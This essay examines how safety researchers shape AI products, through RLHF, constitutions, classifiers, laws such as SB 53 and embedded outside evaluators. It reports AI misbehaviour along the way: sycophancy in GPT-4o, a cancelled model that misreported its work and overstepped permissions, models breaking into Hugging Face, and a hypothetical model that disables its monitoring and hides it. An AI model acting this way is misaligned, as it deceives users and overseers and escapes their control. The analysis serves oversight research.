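Much of a safety researcher's influence depends on her job. If her safeguard becomes compulsory for every training run, she can affect a company's models even if she never persuades an executive. If she writes assessments for a committee that can ignore them, she may achieve very little. Before accepting such a job, she should probably ask whether the committee has ever stopped anything, though Kolter's answer to the Associated Press suggests that OpenAI might not tell her.

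## Safety research that became part of how AI models are built

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, began partly as safety research and became a standard way to train chatbots. People compare a model's answers, and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Like Google's safe defaults, RLHF affects a product without a safety specialist having to persuade anyone.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an attempt to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down as a formula. People compared short stretches of behaviour by simulated robots and Atari-playing programs, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a system a complex new behaviour. The researchers, from OpenAI and DeepMind, included Jan Leike, who later led OpenAI's Superalignment team, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

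### From comparisons to a trained model

OpenAI then applied the method to GPT-3, its main language model at the time, and called the result InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to sample prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers.

The contractors then ranked answers that the models had written. Suppose a user asks whether to quit their job to sell a gadget that their friends have praised. One answer suggests finding some paying customers first, while another calls the plan brilliant. The contractor prefers the cautious answer. OpenAI used rankings like this, on about 33,000 prompts, to train a reward model, a separate model that gives each answer a score, r. Training adjusts the scores to minimise

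−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If the cautious answer scores one point more than the flattering one, σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer it. The quantity to be minimised is about 0.31 if the contractor does prefer it, and 1.31 if the contractor chooses flattery. The scores therefore change most when the reward model was confident and wrong.

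Finally, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The aim is to maximise

r − β log(p_new / p_start),

where p_start is the probability that the model would have given this answer before this stage, p_new is the probability now, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting. If an answer has become ten times as likely and β is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.23. Without a penalty, the model could drift towards odd answers that the reward model happens to overrate.

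### Why product teams wanted it

GPT-3 had learned to continue text, which is different from doing what a user asks. *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (Kahn, 2022) gives Leike's example, in which GPT-3 is asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and might respond with similar requests, such as one to explain the big bang.

In the 2022 results, contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often when it was supposed to stick to a given text. The safety gains were more mixed. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but it was no less biased,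 and it was more toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be toxic.

The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Customers who tried InstructGPT much preferred it, according to Kahn, and OpenAI made it the default for all customers in January 2022. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) calls this the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product.

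Safety researchers worried about models that don't do what people intend, and the same problem annoyed customers. The researchers could therefore offer product teams an improvement instead of asking them to give something up, much as Android's security team could with Rust.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made GPT-3 worse at some standard language tests, a loss known as an "alignment tax". Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training. They warned that companies might not adopt a technique with a high alignment tax.

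### Did it make AI safer or just faster?

Some people who worry about AI think RLHF was too useful to AI developers. Soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Paul Christiano defended his work on the method in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. In the comments, a critic whom Christiano calls Oliver argued that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling chatbots and was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Oliver thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment, and had set off a race between Microsoft and Google.

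Christiano replied that training a model to imitate good conversations would have worked about as well. He thought ChatGPT succeeded largely because anyone could use it and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He also thought others would soon have adopted RLHF anyway.

Christiano and the critic ended up closer than they started. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought forward very advanced AI by one to four weeks, and the critic guessed eight to sixteen. These rough guesses are for ChatGPT as a whole, and the critic attributed at least half of its effect to RLHF. The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was hostile to some users, as an example of what companies got without RLHF, but this relied on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

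If Christiano is right that other people would soon have adopted RLHF, safety researchers did little to speed up AI, but they also did little to change how companies build it. If their work made a big difference, they deserve some blame for the speed-up as well as credit for the better models. Christiano's best answer is that researchers have to solve the basic problems before they can study the harder ones, so getting RLHF working early was useful even if it was inevitable.

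### The flattering update

RLHF trains a model towards whatever preferences the company measures, and safety researchers don't necessarily choose those. For example, in training the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

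Suppose the cautious answer about the gadget scores 2 on the main signal and −1 on users' ratings, because people dislike discouragement. The flattering answer scores 1 on both. If the ratings have weight w, the cautious answer totals 2 − w and the flattering one totals 1 + w, so the flattering answer wins when w is more than 0.5, even if nobody decided that the model should flatter people. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

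OpenAI had staff researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. That process had no test for sycophancy, so the in-house testers who felt that something was off had no test result to support them. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night, before it began the withdrawal. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even a few days of bad advice could reach a lot of people.

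OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems such as deception, even if it could not measure them perfectly. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch.

### A launch cancelled over test results

The new rules seem to have mattered in September 2026. Zeff (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to continue with tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

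OpenAI cancelled the release because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The news came a day before the company's annual developer conference, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

In early 2025 OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to track progress. Poor results on deception have since helped to stop a launch, which is strong evidence that pre-release tests can change what a company ships.

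Other circumstances helped the tests have influence, though. OpenAI had paused training its most capable models that month, after a summer of embarrassing incidents, so its executives may have been unusually willing to listen. An agent that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and customers would have complained. A harder case would be a model that customers love and only the safety staff distrust, as happened in April 2025.

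### Constitutions

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a long document, called a constitution, about how they should behave and why. *Claude's new constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, explains that Claude uses the constitution to produce material that Anthropic can train later models on. Claude writes conversations in which the constitution might be relevant, writes answers that fit it, and ranks possible answers. For the question about the gadget, for example, Claude could consult the constitution and choose the cautious answer, a choice that OpenAI's contractors made by hand for InstructGPT.

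The people who write such a document can affect a huge number of answers without attending launch meetings. Joe Carlsmith helped write this one. According to Anthropic's *Alignment*, the company's alignment team also develops methods and datasets for training Claude. Most of the privacy reviewers and ethics staff at other companies had to comment on products that others were building.

Some outside evidence suggests that the constitution reached a product. In late 2025 Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce much of a document about its values. The document was not in the instructions Anthropic gives the model at the start of a conversation. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed the company had used the document in training.

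However, a model can memorise a document without following it. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and frank. In an Anthropic study quoted by Willison (2026), Claude was sycophantic in only 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Writing down a value and training a model on it is therefore not enough to make the model follow it reliably, although we can't infer from these figures how Claude would have behaved without a constitution.

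### Classifiers and interpretability

Misuse classifiers are programs that look for dangerous requests or answers while people use a model. Anthropic already had filters for chemical and biological weapons when it released Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced model, in September 2026. 吕 (2026) reports in the Chinese news article *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* that the new model was nearly as good at hacking as Anthropic's stronger ones. Anthropic therefore gave it cybersecurity protections previously reserved for those models. These protections restrict high-risk requests and pass some of them to a different model.

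The protections changed the product Anthropic released, but there is no sign that they delayed the release. Anthropic kept the price the same and said the model was over 30% faster than its predecessor. The company also added another classifier to stop people from copying the model's abilities by collecting large numbers of its answers. Safety staff probably did not have to argue hard for this classifier, because it also protects Anthropic's revenue.

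There is less evidence that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has given safety researchers influence. It could help auditors find a model that behaves well only during tests, which ordinary tests might miss. Anthropic lists interpretability tools among its ways of assessing models, but its account of the constitution doesn't mention a release that these tools changed.

### What a safety method costs

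A safety method can make a model less capable, make it refuse harmless requests, use computing power or delay a launch. Even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose it catches 95% of dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. If a service gets 100 million requests a day and 100 of them are dangerous, the classifier stops 95 dangerous requests and about a million harmless ones. A product manager will hear from users whose harmless requests were blocked. Passing suspicious requests to another model, as Anthropic does with some of them, may be easier for product teams to accept than refusing them all.

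RLHF was cheap and had a large commercial benefit, so product teams had a strong reason to use it. Many other safety methods give a company little to sell, and a company that adopts one when its competitors don't may fall behind. This pushes safety researchers towards problems that customers also notice. RLHF is weakest on the problems customers notice least, because it rewards answers that look good to the person judging them, even when the model has fooled that person.

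Companies sometimes accept safety measures that bring them no commercial benefit. Anthropic's November pause will delay its latest model by six weeks while researchers build new protections (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. But the decision covers only this model, and someone will have to make it again for the next one.

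A proposal from the same month, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), would require developers to test every new version of their most capable models for a fixed period before using it for anything else, even inside the company. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems take a long time to appear. With a 90-day wait, a developer's own engineers would always work with models at least three months old. Few companies would volunteer for that while their rivals used newer models, and the plan relies on legislators to set the minimum.

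## Laws and outside assessors that could strengthen safety staff at AI developers

Several governments now require frontier developers to document how they manage severe risks, but none makes them wait a fixed number of days before using a new model. OpenAI and Anthropic have let outside evaluators into their offices. How much these arrangements help safety staff depends on what an individual employee can do with them.

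Suppose a safety researcher at a large developer reads a new model's logs and finds that it sometimes disables the software monitoring it, then hides this. The researcher thinks the company should wait before using the model, but the head of research wants 2,000 of its engineers to start using it on Monday.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

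These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover how the company decides whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. If the framework says a model has to pass a monitoring test before engineers use it, the researcher can tell the head of research that skipping the test would break the law.

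But the company writes the framework. SB 53 doesn't say how safe a model must be, and a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The head of research could therefore try to get the test removed. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Even for a company that only just counts as large under the law, $1 million is less than a day's revenue.

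The ban on false statements may help the researcher more. It covers developers' materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. If she has told executives in writing that the company's monitoring isn't reliable, they would find it hard to claim good faith after announcing that it is.

SB 53 also protects her from retaliation. She can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. If the company punishes her and she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action without the report. A court can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. The AI ethics worker who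 expected to become a whistleblower thought he had considerably less protection than this.

A large developer must also give her an anonymous internal channel. The developer has to update her every month on its investigation and share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any she accuses. This gets her concern to the board without her manager's permission, but if she reports it on Friday, the directors may not hear about it by Monday and might not for three months.

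The special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The researcher qualifies, but an engineer on the training team who noticed the same behaviour might not. The engineer could still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking, but a model can be dangerous even if no one has broken a law. The legislature also removed contractors from the bill's protections. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises such late changes for narrowing eligibility. Luskin (2025) also thinks the rules fall short, but credits them with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell employees their rights.

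The gaps matter because the state needs information from insiders. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the whistleblower rules as a way to enforce the law's publication requirements. An attorney general can check whether a developer has published a framework, but would probably need an employee to report that the developer isn't following it.

### The incident the law missed

California's first AI safety law requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law did not cover the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

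This could happen because of how critical safety incidents are defined. Three of the four kinds require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. A model can break into another company without meeting any of these definitions. The researcher's discovery might fit the fourth, though the company's lawyers could argue that the increase in risk was too small.

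OpenAI had opposed SB 53. A month after the attack, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request itself required little of OpenAI, but the company will find it harder to oppose broader reporting later.

The public can't yet tell how much people have used SB 53. Incident reports and employees' reports are exempt from public records requests, and the first annual summaries are not due until January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services can review incident reports and pass them to other authorities, but the law gives it no power to delay a model's release.

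Judging SB 53 by the releases it has stopped is somewhat unfair, because its supporters wanted it to produce evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and governments check their claims. To check claims well, California must hear enough about serious incidents, have better ways to evaluate models, and find people who can do the checking. One contributor to the paper has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

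### New York and Europe

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* groups the three states' laws together as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million. The state is also creating an oversight office within its financial regulator.

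The version that New York's legislature first passed went further and would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A safety researcher could have told her managers that a release was illegal, even if the company had followed all its own procedures. Hochul negotiated changes that removed this rule and brought the act close to California's. The act has no whistleblower protections, so employees have to rely on New York's general law.

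The European Union's AI Act comes closer to regulating the release itself. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large-scale harm to public safety. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

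Under the safety and security chapter, a company may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. It must also say who is responsible for those risks at every level of the organisation. The code's example gives separate people four jobs:

- A board committee oversees the company's management of risk.
- Executives such as the head of research or head of product manage the risks that their own work creates.
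- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and does not run research or product development.
- An internal auditor or similar person checks whether the whole arrangement works.

Anthropic lacked this separation when Jared Kaplan was its Responsible Scaling Officer. With it, the researcher's head of research would be responsible for the risk of giving the model to engineers, and the researcher could take her objection to an executive who had no stake in meeting Monday's deadline. The code does not give that executive a veto, so they would still need enough authority to win the argument.

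The code also requires companies to give the people responsible for systemic risk "appropriate" staff, money, information and computing power. When OpenAI's Superalignment team asked for chips, it could cite only a public promise. A team in the same position today could cite the code, though managers would have plenty of room to disagree about what is appropriate. Companies must also tell staff about their whistleblower policy every year and must not punish employees for giving the authorities information about systemic risks.

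The European Commission gained its main enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover (about 11 days' revenue), whichever is higher. After four months, it is too early to tell whether the Commission will use these powers against a company that has the required documents but a dangerous model.

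### The cost of writing it all down

Such laws could lead to the symbolic compliance that Waldman found among privacy staff. California alone requires a large developer that launches six models a year to produce six transparency reports, about four summaries of risks from internal use and at least one review of its framework. Safety staff would probably write much of this, which would leave them less time to test models.

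The paperwork has some benefits, because a company that has to describe its safeguards for internal use must first find out what they are. This gives safety staff a reason to ask questions that other teams might have ignored. However, the FDA can reject the long reports that human factors engineers write at medical device companies, while the office that receives California's quarterly summaries can't refuse anything. A manager can therefore leave the researcher to write the summary and launch anyway.

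### The committee that can halt OpenAI's releases

The strongest formal power over an AI release came from charity law. OpenAI began as a non-profit, so it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose its plan to become a more conventional company. In October 2025, both allowed the restructuring with conditions.

Delaware's conditions keep the Safety and Security Committee under the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The committee can require safeguards, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board and not on the company's, but he can attend the company's board meetings and see the information its directors receive. When the company's directors decide safety and security questions, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

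OpenAI's executives can't abolish this veto by editing a policy, but only a few part-time directors hold it. The researcher would have to get her evidence to them, and the published conditions don't give individual employees a right to address them. A power to halt releases also helps less with a model that the company plans to reserve for its own engineers, though the committee could still require safeguards.

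### Federal orders from outside the company

The federal government can act much faster. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned to the market on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

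Withdrawing two leading products for 19 days is a bigger intervention than almost any safety specialist has achieved from inside a company. But the order bypassed Anthropic's safety staff. It bound the company whether or not they agreed, and it gave them no role in the next decision.

Such orders could still strengthen safety staff indirectly, as the FDA's requirements strengthen human factors engineers. The FDA publishes what it expects, but The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. A company that doesn't know the government's criteria has more reason to hire people who can talk to officials than to listen to the staff who test its models. Executives might also discourage candid written warnings if they feared officials would use them to justify a withdrawal.

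### METR's staff at Anthropic

Some outside evaluators now work inside AI companies as embedded assessors, with access similar to that of the company's own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving this access to a team from METR. Anthropic and other companies had also signed a White House accord in which they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

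Six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) states that Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* says the company can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

An assessor could help the researcher in a way that a colleague can't, because the assessor doesn't need a promotion from the head of research, has no shares in the company and can tell the public that a safeguard is weak. But the assessor can't stop the model either, and Anthropic can presumably decline to renew the arrangement.

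METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best test so far of what outsiders can establish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the old terms, although it came out five days after the October announcement. They saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it made no redactions.

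Anthropic had argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. But METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

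That last finding is a good argument for giving outsiders access, because nobody could have reached it from the public report. An Anthropic employee who had been complaining about the monitoring could now cite a respected organisation that agreed. But METR checked Anthropic's argument against evidence that Anthropic had chosen and written up. If the report had left out a serious incident, the reviewers would probably not have known.

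In November METR published two studies based on much wider access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

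Greater access therefore meant that readers had to take more on trust. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how to speed up AI research would be valuable to its rivals. METR could at least tell readers that the redactions had removed important evidence, which is better than publishing a redacted report that looks complete.

These reviews can change what a company writes. After an earlier review, METR (2026) said in May that it expected Anthropic to update its public report along the lines they had discussed. There is less evidence that the reviews change a company's actions. Anthropic paused the release of new advanced models about six weeks after the October review, but it had several other reasons to do so.

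### Four pilots at OpenAI

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire studies what happens inside models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

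The published terms for the other two are more detailed. They come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and from Apollo statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Six weeks | Four months, with six staff |
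| Question | Do OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating? | Do models try to subvert their developers' controls, and would anyone notice? |
| Access | A few models, including at least one kept inside OpenAI, and selected tests and records | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
| Limits on publication | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

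Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI pays for computing power but does not pay Transluce or its staff.

Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose the researcher worked at OpenAI and told Apollo about the model that disables its monitoring. If OpenAI declined to confirm her account, Apollo could say so, but it couldn't report the behaviour until it had found it independently. A rule like this prevents assessors from publishing rumours, but it also means they can do much less to help employees whose evidence they can't reproduce.

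OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take concerns to the committee directly. This part of the agreement got less attention but is the most promising, because it would connect people who can examine a model with people who can halt a release. The committee could also learn about a problem from someone other than OpenAI's executives.

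NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agreed, but welcomed it because OpenAI had acted voluntarily. The first dispute arose in less than three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that the limits on access might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models could act against users.

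Outsiders can't tell whose account of the agreement is correct. But Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work, and it could complain in public while the pilot was still running, which few employees could do and expect to keep their access.

### Whether anyone knows how to audit an AI company

An auditor normally checks a specific claim against an accepted standard. As Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, AI companies do not yet make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of their models, and researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. Better access would not solve this problem. A model might do well on a test of its intentions only because its training taught it to pass such tests. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish more of their evidence, so that researchers can argue about it and develop standards.

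Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it may be reluctant to conclude that they should stop using a popular model.

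The lack of standards affects employees as well as auditors. If the researcher and an assessor both think the model is dangerous, the head of research can still answer that their tests prove nothing, and they have no accepted standard for resolving the disagreement before Monday. The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof. None of the American state laws requires the head of research to show that the model is safe before the engineers start using it. The European code comes closest, but it lets the company judge its own evidence.
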